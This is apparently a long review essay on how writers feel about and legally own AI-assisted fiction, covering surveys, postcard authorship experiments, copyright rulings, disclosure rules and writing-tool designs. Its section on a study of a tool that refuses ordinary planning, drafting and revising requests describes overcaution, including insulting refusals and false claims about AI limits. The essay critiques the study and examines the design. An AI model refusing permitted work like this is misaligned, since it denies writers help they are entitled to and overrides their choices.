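Writers in every mode accepted AI help with keeping track of characters and research, which many saw as an extension of the software they already used. They also welcomed AI feedback, partly because they found it hard to judge the emotional motives behind other people's comments. They disagreed about using AI for drafting and revising. One writer compared the offer of AI help to asking a trained racing driver "if they'd want to use a self-driving car".

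Many writers also wanted to limit the AI, for example by having it offer creative ideas only when asked. Even a young writer who mostly wrote for fun wanted to "block, limit, and define" how the AI behaved. Some writers who had dismissed AI became more open when the researchers asked them to imagine a very cautious assistant. Biermann, Ma and Yoon had already argued for restraint in *From Tool to Companion* (2022), whose subtitle states that storywriters want AI to respect their values and writing strategies.

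The table gives the researchers' overall judgement from interviews, not a count of answers, and the participants mostly reacted to sketches. The Fabula study partly supports the table, because writers who had used a working tool also valued feedback and preferred to rewrite the dialogue themselves. But the study also shows that writers can welcome a kind of help in principle and dislike a tool that provides it. Writers in all three modes had said they would accept a tool organising the story for them, and Fabula did this, yet one participant found the app "very stressful" to use.

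### Professionals keep the work they are best at

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people in the United States who write for a living. Participants rated how much they did different kinds of tasks themselves or with AI. They used AI most for work that was repetitive, difficult, not essential to their role or outside their expertise, and least for tasks in which they considered themselves experts.

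This division of work is sensible, but it could stop people from developing new expertise. Some participants had given up on skills they considered "under-developed" because AI could fill the gap. A business writer reported spending less time learning because AI could do the task. The hobbyist in Reza and colleagues' interviews who let AI describe settings could face the same problem, since practice might have made those descriptions easier to write.

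Professionals don't always choose what they hand over. One copywriter whose agency required AI said it took some of the "spark" out of the process. A writer in that position may put less of themselves into the text even if they would rather have written all of it.

### Seeing AI as a rival, a partner or both

The survey by Varanasi and colleagues was mainly meant to compare two attitudes to AI, rivalry and collaboration. They measured rivalry with six statements, such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work", and collaboration with three, including one about having to collaborate with AI to get good results. Participants also rated their productivity and their job satisfaction, which is different from satisfaction with a text. They then reported whether they put more or less effort into developing each of 21 skills than before they used AI.

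The table shows how strongly each attitude was associated with each outcome after the researchers accounted for the other attitude, age, sex and education. A value of 0.31 means people one standard deviation higher on the attitude scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on the outcome. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome, as reported by the writer | Rivalry | Collaboration |
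|---|---|---|
| Effort put into skills overall | 0.23* | 0.08 |
| Effort put into writing skills | 0.21* | 0.00 |
| Productivity | 0.05 | 0.31* |
| Job satisfaction | 0.01 | 0.19* |
| Reshaping their own tasks | 0.22* | 0.48* |
| Reshaping their working relationships | 0.30* | 0.23* |

Writers who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into their skills, and writers who saw it as a collaborator reported being more productive and more satisfied with their jobs. The associations with effort and job satisfaction are weak, since all the factors together explained about 7% of the variation in effort and 5% of the variation in job satisfaction.

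Varanasi and colleagues also write that collaboration with AI leads to "long-term skill deterioration", but their results do not establish this. They measured effort, not skill, and people who saw AI as a collaborator did not report significantly less effort (the estimated association was slightly positive). Some participants described letting skills lapse, but the survey does not show that this was more common among those who saw AI as a collaborator.

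The researchers then sorted participants into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each attitude. The 146 people who scored high on both reported the most effort on skills overall and were more productive than people who scored low on both. The 108 who scored high only on collaboration were the most productive. The four groups did not differ significantly for writing skills in particular. Considering the two attitudes in combination also did not explain effort on skills significantly better than considering them separately, so there is little evidence that combining them adds a benefit.

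NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), the university's summary of the research, says that treating AI as both competitor and partner "produces the best long-term outcomes". The research surveyed people only once, so it can't show this. Writers who already work hard at their craft may be more likely to see AI as a rival, so the effort could come before the attitude. An employer could also influence both attitudes and outcomes. Of the people who scored high on both attitudes, 59% worked somewhere that encouraged the use of AI, and an employer with a clear policy may also provide better training or more interesting work. To test the claim, researchers would need to follow the same writers for several years, or change some writers' attitudes and see whether their habits changed too.

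In the survey, poets and authors were more concentrated in the group that scored high on rivalry and low on collaboration, while technical and business writers mostly scored high on collaboration. Ghostwriters, whose work appears under someone else's name, were also well represented in the high-collaboration group. The researchers advise caution about these differences because some roles had few participants. Only 8% of participants worked in the arts and 14% in publishing, and the researchers deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative views of AI, so the size of each group doesn't show how common an attitude is among writers.

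### The case for automating a novel

In *370 books in 20 months* (The Straits Times, 2026), the news agency AFP interviews a South African writer who uses the name Coral Hart. She has published 371 titles with AI since February 2025, about one every 39 hours, and many of them are romances. She had already worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI.

Hart decides on the concept, the style, the characters and an outline of each chapter. Her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence. When she started, it could write only a paragraph at a time, and each paragraph usually took two or three prompts. Next, AI edits the draft for structure and looks for mistakes such as dropped plot threads or a character whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader rewrites some of the text and removes phrases that sound like AI.

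Hart supplies the plan and leaves the dialogue to AI, whereas many of the Fabula participants were willing to take ideas and structure from the tool but wanted to write the dialogue themselves. She considers her plan essential because a model told only to write a book returns "a flaming dumpster fire of trash".

Her first reason for working this way is speed. In a New York Times interview quoted in Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*, she compared an author who needs six months for a book with one who can generate a book in a day, and asked, "who's going to win the race?" Her second reason is that readers are content. "Books are selling," she told AFP, adding that readers return rubbish books instead of reading them. She also thinks authors' objections won't make the technology go away.

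Heavy automation makes sense on these terms. She uses market research to choose most of her subjects for particular readers, so she has less reason than a literary novelist to protect a personal vision, and she can spend the time she saves on another book. She estimates that she has sold more than a million books and earned over US$1 million so far in 2026. The earlier report put her sales at about 50,000, although the two totals may not cover the same books or formats.

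Even if Hart's books sell well, that doesn't show that she feels they are hers. The theory of psychological ownership gives reasons for and against expecting her to. She controls the premise and invented the process, but at one book every 39 hours she can't know each novel as closely as someone who has spent a year on it. She might feel more ownership of the system than of any single book, but AFP's article doesn't report whether she does.

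### When the writing is the point

Some writers value the process of writing itself. A screenwriter in an earlier study by the NYU team said that letting AI do her work would make her "miserable inside", according to NYU Tandon. One of the Fabula participants similarly distinguished between "writing and creating text". A better model wouldn't solve the problem for such writers, because it would save them time they want to spend writing.

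Hart's argument about the race doesn't apply to hobbyists, who aren't competing, but it is harder to dismiss for someone who loves the work and also lives on it. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of the 258 published British novelists surveyed said generative AI had already reduced their income. Two-thirds of all respondents, including agents and editors, listed genre authors among those most vulnerable to displacement. A romance novelist who would rather write every sentence may therefore start automating to keep up, and feel the loss of control that Hart doesn't seem to mind.

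Some writers hand over part of their work to AI, rather than all or none of it. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* reports a BookBub survey of more than 1,200 authors, roughly a third of whom used generative AI for plotting or writing. That figure combines people who ask for a plot twist with people who generate whole chapters, and it doesn't show why they use AI.

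### Which differences between writers have researchers measured?

Researchers have put numbers on some differences between writers, but have only described others in interviews.

| Difference | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Confident and less confident writers | Measured: confident writers would give up less pay for a drafted story (Li and colleagues) |
| Regular and occasional writers | Measured for essays: longer suggestions improved occasional writers' texts more (Dhillon and colleagues) |
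| Seeing AI as a rival or a collaborator | Measured once, through writers' own reports (Varanasi and colleagues) |
| Film, theatre and novice writers | Measured in very small groups (Mirowski and colleagues) |
| Writing for fun, to a brief or as an art | Described in interviews (Behrooz and colleagues) |
| Planning ahead or discovering the story | Described; Fabula's designers assumed it and writers recognised it |
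| Guarding the ideas or the sentences | Described in interviews (Reza and colleagues) |
| Valuing the process or the finished book | Described by individual writers |

None of these studies compared how much ownership different kinds of writers lose when a tool does the same share of the work. The interviews suggest that people writing as an art would lose the most and people writing to a brief the least. Gardeners might also lose more than architects when a tool writes the draft, because gardeners work out the plot by drafting.

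Researchers could test both ideas by asking writers why they write and how they plan, then having each of them write one chapter of their current project without AI and another with the same AI drafting tool. Asking the writers to rate their sense of ownership of both chapters a month later would show whether any loss lasts. The study would still leave out writers who refuse to use AI, whose sense of ownership may suffer most from using it.

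## Do people put their names to text they do not feel they own?

Draxler and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 to see whose name people would put on AI-written text, using postcards rather than fiction. Many people thought the text belonged to the AI but signed only their own names, which the researchers called the AI ghostwriter effect.

### Four postcards from New York

In the first experiment, in July 2022, 30 native English speakers imagined they were visiting New York and made four postcards to a friend. They wrote one themselves. GPT-3 supplied the text of the other three, and participants had a different amount of control over each. They then uploaded every postcard to a blog-style website, where they could type anything into the author field.

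Afterwards, they answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from "me" to "AI". They used the same scale to rate who had controlled the content.

| | Edited | Chosen | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants could do | Change up to 30 words of an AI postcard | Pick one of three AI postcards | Accept the only one offered |
| Perceived control, compared with writing by hand | Lower | Much lower | Much lower |
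| Ownership, compared with writing by hand | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| People who named the AI as an author (out of 30) | 6 or 7 | 6 | 7 |
| People who named only the AI | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Each time, at least 23 of the 30 participants did not credit the AI, even for a postcard they had only received. The few who credited it seem to have considered their own contribution. Everyone who credited the AI for an edited postcard also listed a person, while most who credited it for a received postcard listed only the AI.

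### Did more influence increase ownership?

People felt more ownership of postcards they wrote by hand than of those written with AI. Ownership did not differ significantly between the edited, chosen and received postcards, although people felt more in control when they could edit. Only the first result supports the claim in the paper's abstract that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

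The abstract's claim rests partly on a regression, a calculation that estimates how one rating changes with another while holding other factors constant. In simplified form, the researchers' model was:

ownership = typical level for the method + 0.21 × perceived control + an adjustment for the person

If two people both edit their postcards and one rates their control 20 points higher on the 100-point scale, the model predicts that this person's ownership will be about 4 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 7. People who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership, but the link was weak. This correlation doesn't show that letting someone change 30 words makes a text feel more like theirs. Draxler and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the level of influence did not affect ownership directly.

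Perceived control may not be the cause either. Someone who liked a postcard might have reported both more control and more ownership. But 30 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from editing, and a writer who could change the whole text might have felt differently.

The ownership question also has a weakness, because participants had to say whom the text *should* belong to. They might have thought the postcard should be theirs because they had requested it, without feeling attached to it, or they might have been fond of it and still thought it should belong to the AI.

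### Would people credit a human ghostwriter?

The second experiment, in December 2022, tested whether people treat an AI that writes for them differently from a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 participants received two postcards they couldn't edit, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a ghostwriter called Sasha. Sasha didn't exist, and GPT-3 had written all the postcards. This time participants chose the author or authors from a list that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha".

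| | Supposed AI ghostwriter | Supposed human ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Named the ghostwriter | 71 (74%) | 79 (82%) |
| Left the ghostwriter out | 25 (26%) | 17 (18%) |
| Thought labelling such texts should be compulsory | 59 (61%) | 63 (66%) |

The share of people naming the AI rose from 23% for received postcards in the first experiment to 74% in the second. Draxler and colleagues think the list made the difference because it showed people that they could name the AI. That is likely, but the participants were also new, the instructions now called the AI a ghostwriter, and ChatGPT had just come out. Even with the AI's name on the list, a quarter of participants did not name the AI.

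Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit AI much less readily than a human ghostwriter, but only eight more people named the human. The paper reports a statistically significant difference, with a test result of 31.92, which doesn't fit these counts. The test it describes uses only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other:

test result = (named only the human − named only the AI)² ÷ (named only the human + named only the AI)

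The difference in the brackets is 8, so the numerator is 64. The denominator is at least 8, so the result can't be higher than 8. The difference between the two ghostwriters would be significant if no more than 16 people had treated them differently, but the published counts don't show how many did.

Participants claimed slightly more ownership when they believed an AI had written the postcard than when they believed Sasha had, perhaps because they saw the AI as a tool and Sasha as a person with a claim of her own. This difference was only just significant. People who felt that a postcard belonged to the AI were also only slightly more likely to name the AI as an author (a correlation of 0.24).

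### Reasons for leaving the AI out

In the first experiment, 17 of the 30 participants thought that people shouldn't have to label texts written with AI. Many saw the AI as a tool. One participant in the second experiment pointed out that "we don't mark that we used Word". Others thought it was enough for the sender to check the text, or noted that human ghostwriters had always worked without credit. Some worried that people "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

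The other 13 thought labelling should be compulsory. They wanted readers to know whether a person or an algorithm was addressing them, and one said that hiding it "feels a bit like cheating". In the second experiment, some people also mentioned legal trouble, and a few wanted to credit the AI to show how far the technology had come. When the ghostwriter was human, they mentioned hurt feelings and intellectual property.

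At most seven people named the AI on any one kind of postcard, so for each kind, at least six of the 13 who favoured compulsory labels left it out. Their choices may still have been consistent with their views, because the website had a field for the author but none for a note such as "written with GPT-3", and a person can think readers should know about the AI without considering it an author.

A name on a postcard also mainly tells the reader who sent it. People sign greeting cards without claiming to have written the printed verses. A name on the cover of a novel is a much stronger claim to have written the text. Novelists might therefore be more reluctant than the participants to sign text they don't feel they own, but they might also have more to lose by admitting that AI wrote it.

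Both experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot and before journals such as *Nature* had published rules on crediting AI. Repeating them now with short stories and separate fields for the author and the tools used would show whether people want to hide the AI or don't regard it as an author.

### When does copyright protect the text?

Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying the expression in a work, such as the wording of a story, but not the ideas behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that work made with AI qualifies only if a human determined enough of the expression, and that copyright covers only what the human contributed.

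The Office concludes that prompts alone don't give people enough control, at least with the tools available in January 2025. To illustrate this, its staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled these in. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. A prompt for the bicycle-shop scene leaves similar gaps, such as what the older sister says when she sees the ledger.

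Revising a prompt many times doesn't give someone copyright in the output, because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. The US Copyright Office compares a revised prompt to another roll of the dice. Choosing the best result doesn't make someone its author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Office the example of a person who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The person didn't paint the picture, even if it matches their idea perfectly.

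The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree. They told the Office that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the result to reflect their own conception of the work. The Office accepts that future tools might give people that much control. Models have since become better at following instructions, which strengthens the professors' case, but even a model that followed instructions perfectly would have to fill in whatever the prompt left out.

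Writers have a better claim to copyright when their own expression ends up in the finished text. Copyright can protect a writer's creative changes to an AI draft and creative arrangement of AI material, but not the AI's own sentences. For one comic book, the US Copyright Office registered the human author's text and the way she had combined it with the pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Writers who use AI to brainstorm or outline, and then write the text themselves, keep full protection for what they write.

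The table compares these principles with the evidence on ownership.

| What the writer does | Sense of ownership | Copyright, according to the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a long prompt | Higher than with a very short prompt (Joshi and Vogel) | Doesn't cover the AI's text |
| Picks one of several AI texts | No detectable gain over receiving one (Draxler and colleagues) | Doesn't cover the chosen text |
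| Edits an AI draft | Mixed evidence | Covers creative changes only |
| Plans with AI and writes alone | Slightly lower than without AI (Gero and colleagues, for essays) | Covers the writer's text |

Felt ownership and copyright differ most over ideas and effort. Both can make a text feel like the writer's own, but neither gives the writer copyright in it.

### Owned in feeling or in law

Suppose a novelist writes a page-long prompt that sets out everything that happens in the bicycle-shop scene, rejects 29 versions over a weekend and publishes the thirtieth unchanged. The scene may feel like theirs, since they planned it, worked on it and know it well. But under the Copyright Office's approach, they have no copyright in the sentences the AI wrote, and someone else might be free to reprint them. The novelist could still have copyright in the prompt and in any of their own sentences that appear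 in the scene.

Conversely, a writer could legally own most of a chapter and feel that somebody else had written it. This could happen if they drafted it by hand in the first person and asked an AI to put it into the third. The Office discusses this kind of conversion as a way for human expression to pass into an AI's output, and copyright protects the writer's expression if it is still recognisable. But the chapter may not feel like the writer's own, because the AI has removed every "I" and may also have smoothed the sentences, as the models in van Nuenen's study did.

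The answer also depends on the country. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in an AI-generated image because its creator had used more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but the court gave weight to repeated prompting, which the US Copyright Office disregards. When the Office wrote its report, British law also protected some computer-generated works with no human author.

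### What the American courts have decided

The Office's report is guidance, and courts can disagree with it. So far, they have settled only the simplest case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its sole author, and a federal appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026). This left the ruling in place without the Supreme Court deciding the question.

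Few novelists want to name an AI as their author, so *Allen v. Perlmutter* matters more to them. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce an image with the AI generator Midjourney, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). He is challenging the US Copyright Office's refusal to register it. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures, while the Office expects AI users to control every detail. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas, which Midjourney turned into a picture. It adds that he could have registered his Photoshop changes if he had given up his claim to the AI-generated parts, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*.

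Frankfurt Kurnit, also a law firm, expects this to be the first ruling to directly address how much human direction copyright requires. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) came out. A win for Allen would help the novelist with 30 versions of a scene. If Allen loses, writers will have more reason to rework AI drafts in their own words and keep records of what they changed.

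### Who has to know about the AI?

Writers may have to disclose their use of AI even if they never name it as an author. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, anyone registering it with the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose that material and briefly describe the human contribution. By January 2025, the Office had registered hundreds of works with such disclosures.

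Amazon introduced its own rule in September 2023 for people who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. They must tell Amazon if an AI tool created the text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards. They don't have to declare text they wrote themselves and then improved with AI. Amazon collects this information for its own use and doesn't require a label for readers.

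Amazon's rule therefore depends on who wrote first. The books that Coral Hart's system drafts from her outlines would count as AI-generated no matter how much a proofreader rewrites them. But a writer who lets AI polish a handwritten chapter until it no longer sounds like them would not have to declare it. The rule roughly matches the evidence that people feel more ownership when they write first, but it can miss writers whose voice disappears in revision.

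The Authors Guild, an American organisation for professional writers, acknowledges in its *AI Best Practices for Authors* that some writers already use AI in their work. The Guild advises writers to tell their publishers about AI-generated text in a manuscript, since publishing contracts usually require authors to promise that the work is their own. It also encourages them to tell readers when a book contains a substantial amount of AI-generated text.

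In January 2025, the Guild also launched a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a person wrote. Minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, are allowed. The mark relies on authors to be truthful, but a writer who could otherwise conceal AI use by saying nothing would have to make a false statement to use the mark on an AI-written book. Amazon also asks authors directly about AI use. The postcard experiments suggest that asking could increase disclosure, since far more people named the AI when the form mentioned it.

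### The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish what a writer did. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, had published the novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") with the Quebec publisher Boréal. He was accused of using AI to write it, which he denied, but he admitted plagiarism. In *Utilisation de l'IA*, Fragasso-Marquis (2026) reported on 14 October that Boréal had no proof of AI use, though it condemned the plagiarism without reservation.

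A week later, Boréal announced that it had new evidence that AI had played a part in writing the novel. Fabris (2026) explains in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* that the evidence was traces of AI in the files' metadata, which is information stored with a file, such as which program created it. Boréal said Orélien had repeatedly assured the publisher that he had never used AI to create the book. It won't reprint the novel or publish anything else by him, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Orélien acknowledged using AI, but only for "research", Bossa (2026) reported in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*.

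| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Orélien committed plagiarism | His own admission |
| He used AI for research | His own admission |
| AI played a part in writing the novel | Boréal's conclusion from the files; he had denied it |
| AI wrote particular sentences | Traces in metadata don't establish this by themselves |

Orélien and Boréal may also disagree about what counts as writing. A novelist who asks a chatbot about life in a city and copies the answer into their notes has used AI while planning the book. They might honestly say that they wrote every sentence, while the publisher might feel that the novelist had broken a promise not to use AI at all. Using a chatbot for research this way wouldn't affect the novelist's American copyright in the sentences they wrote. The traces could also come from generated prose, in which case the denial would be false. To avoid such disputes,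 a publisher would need to ask separately about AI use in planning, drafting and revising before the book comes out.

Some writers disclose their use of AI voluntarily. *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l'IA, en toute transparence* (Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux, 2026) contrasts Orélien with the French author Sébastien Bailly, who speaks openly about using AI in his writing. Readers who object to AI can then avoid Bailly's books, and his publisher has no hidden AI use to discover. But disclosure doesn't show whether a writer feels they own the book, since a writer who is open about using AI can still feel it is entirely theirs, and one who hides it may not.

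## Which designs keep the writer in charge, and what do they cost?

Publishers and copyright offices judge finished texts, but designers of writing tools can act earlier, by changing what help a tool gives and how. Most designs that protect control or ownership make the writer do more work, and some also break the writer's concentration, cause worry or withhold help the writer asked for.

### Comments in the margin instead of a rewrite

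A writer who asks a chatbot to find problems in a chapter usually gets a list or a rewritten passage in a separate window, and has to work out where each change belongs. *AnchoredAI* describes a tool that puts comments in the margin of a Word document instead. The writer asks a question about the whole document, such as where the verb tenses disagree. The model, GPT-4o, returns comments that each quote the exact words they refer to, and the software attaches each comment to those words. If the quoted words appear more than once, as "ledger" would in the bicycle-shop story, the software widens the quotation to the sentence and then the paragraph until only one place matches. It discards comments on words that aren't in the document.

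Twenty-two university students tried this tool and an ordinary chat window on argumentative essays from an American college admissions test. With each tool, they spent up to eight minutes improving the language of one essay and up to eight minutes improving the structure of another.

| Average result | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words pasted at a time, improving language | 199 | 35 |
| Words pasted at a time, improving structure | 186 | 69 |
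| Share of the essay changed, improving language | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| "I am the main contributor" (apparently out of 5) | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Felt in control (apparently out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 52 | 81 |
| Effort (0–100) | 41 | 73 |

All these differences were statistically significant. One student using the chat window "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay". With comments, students made smaller changes and felt that more of the revision was theirs. When they worked on structure, they changed about as much of the essay with either tool, but still pasted much less at a time with comments.

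Students had to put in much more effort, but they did not report more frustration, and several thought the extra thinking was worthwhile. The researchers call this effort a "desirable difficulty", a term from psychology for obstacles that help people learn. The study doesn't show whether the effort improved the essays. The researchers conclude that quality was comparable, but their results include no quality scores.

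Students received an average of 14.5 comments per essay, or about one every half-minute, which may explain some of the effort. A tool that showed only the five most important comments might be less tiring, but the tool would then control which problems the writer sees.

The students were also revising strangers' essays, and the survey questions were about their contribution to "this revision". Someone can feel responsible for a set of corrections without feeling attached to the essay. A novelist revising their own chapter already feels it is theirs, so the choice of tool might affect their sense of ownership less, or a wholesale rewrite might reduce it more. The experiment compared smaller suggestions, placed where they applied, with larger ones in a separate window. Because students could paste wording from the comments, it did not compare pure criticism with AI text.

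### One tool presented as a robot, a control panel and a magic quill

Designers can also change how a tool looks without changing what it does. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, nine professional creative writers and nine other people each used one of three versions of the same tool for 15 minutes. All three used GPT-3.5 Turbo to add a paragraph to the end of the writer's text. "Wordsworth" was a chat window with a robot icon. "Autowrite" had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which had any effect. "Magic Quill" had a single sparkling button.

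The title comes from a novelist and playwright who used Autowrite. He recalled that in the 1950s nobody wanted a pancake batter that needed only water, because using it felt like cheating. The makers therefore told people to add an egg it didn't need, which gave them the feeling of a "homemade touch".

Snopes, a fact-checking website, finds little truth in the usual version of this story, which is about cake mix. The market researcher Ernest Dichter did advise the food company General Mills to leave home bakers something to do, such as adding eggs. But manufacturers had argued over fresh and dried eggs since the 1940s, and Tasting Table's *Stir Mix-A-Lot* dates a patent for a mix that required fresh eggs to 1935. Fresh eggs also made better cakes. Pillsbury kept dried eggs in its mixes and still became one of the two leading brands. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Betty Crocker Cake Mix*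 nevertheless presents the egg as the change that improved sales.

According to Snopes, the more important result of Dichter's work was that companies encouraged people to decorate their cakes. One magazine's Humpty Dumpty cake took about twelve hours. Adding a real egg improved the cake, and decorating it took effort, so neither was the token contribution that the cake-mix legend suggests is enough to make people feel something is theirs.

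Autowrite's sliders had no effect on the text, but five of the six people who used them treated the settings as an important way to control it. One felt more confident because "if I like it, I can make it better by controlling that parameter". Another noticed that the sliders "didn't really seem to make much difference". Fake controls can make some writers feel more in control, at least for 15 minutes, but only by misleading them. A writer who sets "creativity" to 20 to protect a quiet ending needs that setting to change what the tool writes.

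People who used the chat version seemed to focus on ideas instead of settings. They talked about who had supplied the plot or the concept, and a comedy writer complained that the AI couldn't defend its choices as a human partner would. The researchers attribute this to the presentation, since Wordsworth could only continue the text.

This part of the evidence is weak. The paper quotes four people in support, but one of them had used Autowrite. Two of the other three were not professional writers, and the study found that non-professionals tended to base ownership on ideas anyway, while professionals cared more about wording. A professional novelist who used the chat version no longer felt like the sole author because the AI had added its own language to the text. With six people per version and no ratings, the study can't separate the effect of the robot from differences between the writers.

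### Showing how much the AI wrote

If writers misjudge how much they contributed, a tool could show them. In *Plotania*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested a fiction editor with two optional features. One colours human and AI text differently and displays a running percentage for each, and the other shows comments from simulated readers. Twenty hobbyist and emerging writers each wrote a story in four 12-minute sessions, one each for the opening, development, climax and ending. Each session used a different combination of the features.

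| Average rating (1–7) | Neither | Display only | Readers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could tell who wrote what | 5.00 | 5.95 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Awareness of the audience | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Creative agency | 5.31 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 5.44 |
| Creative flow | 5.85 | 5.65 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

The display helped people tell their own contributions from the AI's. This is the only effect in the table that the study was large enough to establish. People also used the AI slightly less with the display alone, about 2.4 times per session compared with 3.0.

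The percentages upset some people. One had written 300 to 400 words of outline, yet the display showed a larger share for the AI. Another worried that publishing platforms would judge their work the same way. A third wanted to write more in response. Using the AI less could be good for ownership, but Hu and colleagues suspect that people avoided useful help to get a better score.

Part of the problem was that the score largely ignored the planning behind the words. A second language model compared versions of the text and gave the AI most of the credit for anything it added. Suppose a writer plans the bicycle-shop scene in 300 words and the AI turns the plan into a scene of 900 words. The human share is 0% if the tool counts only the words in the finished scene, and 25% if it counts the outline too. If it counts the main events, the share could be close to 100%. The percentage depends on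 what the designer decided to count, so it is less exact than it looks.

Such displays don't have to cause anxiety. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes an earlier system by Hoque and colleagues that recorded where each piece of text came from, and which increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by making them think about the AI's part. One of the ten fiction authors whom Hu and colleagues interviewed before building Plotania had asked to see the ratio "at any time". Hu and colleagues now recommend hiding the ratio while people write and showing it when they stop. This might inform writers without putting pressure on them, but Hu and colleagues haven't tested it.

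### Simulated readers

In Plotania, GPT-4o plays readers such as a "Ruthless Reviewer", an "Emotional Friend" and a "Plot Pace Master", who comment on the story without being asked. According to the paper's abstract, these readers made writers more aware of their audience but lowered their creative agency, which here roughly means perceived control.

The ratings don't support such a firm conclusion. Awareness rose by 0.42 points and agency fell by 0.12, but neither measure differed significantly between the four combinations. Hu and colleagues calculated that the study had only about a 3% chance of detecting a difference in agency as small as the ones it observed. Agency was also highest when people had the readers and the display together. Simulated readers might reduce perceived control, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

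The fall in creative flow was larger, at 0.80 points, and seems more believable because the comments arrived while people were still writing. Participants in *Reactive Writers* were interrupted in the same way, and stopped thinking about their own sentence to read the AI's. Even so, Hu and colleagues report no significance test for flow and describe their numerical results as exploratory.

Despite the interruptions, 11 of the 20 people found the sessions with only the readers the most creatively satisfying. One valued the company because "creating alone can be quite lonely". After a warning that the plot was too dense, the same person stopped four times in later writing to check the pace. Hobbyists may find the company and practice worth some lost concentration.

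Writers who had only the readers feature rated their agency at 5.80 on average in the development session and 4.70 in the ending, while those with neither feature averaged 6.00 in the ending. Writers might want to protect the ending from other people's opinions. But each average comes from only five people, so a couple of individuals could have produced the whole pattern.

### A tool that refuses to write

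A writer can ignore a comment or a percentage and paste in the AI's text anyway. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, explored a much stronger measure, in which the tool declines ordinary requests. Each of 22 creative writers brought one typical request for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. They saw GPT-4o answer these normally, then read at least 18 refusals of the same requests.

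Each refusal included a reason why it was wrong to ask an AI for this, a reason why an AI couldn't do it as a human would, and three alternatives, such as visiting a new café. Some began with a question about why the writer wanted help. The tone ranged from romantic to insulting, and one reply began, "No. I'm not here to spoon-feed your narrative laziness".

The writers were more open to refusals of creative requests than of technical ones, such as looking up a fact or correcting grammar. They differed on timing. One didn't want a refusal at the beginning, when it would be easier to give up, while another objected to being refused once they knew what they wanted to write. Some took the insults as a challenge, and others found them too personal.

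Refusals changed some people's plans. One writer was ready to edit whatever the AI produced, but decided to look for other people's real experiences first. Another thought AI could complete a story but preferred to write it alone, because otherwise "it is not your stuff anymore".

These reactions came from study participants who knew the refusals were coming and had already seen a normal answer. Qin and colleagues did not measure ownership or check whether anyone visited the café. A writer who is refused help right before a deadline might switch to another chatbot.

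The reasons given for refusing were also questionable. One refusal message said that an AI lacked the human experience to write a meaningful story outline, although the writer had just watched the AI answer the same request. Writers who know what current models can do would have even less reason to believe this. Designers who want the writer to do the planning could say so in the message without making claims about the AI's limits.

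A more basic objection is that refusing overrides the writer's choice of when the tool acts, which is part of control. An adult who asks for an outline may be tired, disabled, short of time or uninterested in outlining. A company that withholds the outline for the sake of that person's creativity imposes its own view of how people should write. Qin and colleagues recognise that people may react against a loss of control, and propose letting writers customise what the tool refuses, when it refuses and in what tone.

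Customisation answers much of the objection, because the tool then enforces the writer's own rule. But Qin and colleagues were interested in refusals precisely because people can get round gentler obstacles, and writers can get round refusals too if they can switch them off. One compromise would be a rule that the writer sets but cannot cancel until it expires. On Monday, for example, a novelist could tell the tool not to write any dialogue for chapter three before Friday. The novelist could still use other chatbots, so the rule would work more as a reminder than as a barrier.

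### Which of the five design patterns did researchers test?

Zhang and colleagues end *Who Owns the Text?* with five design patterns for preserving authorship. They built all five into their sentence-completion editor, but their experiment properly tested only one.

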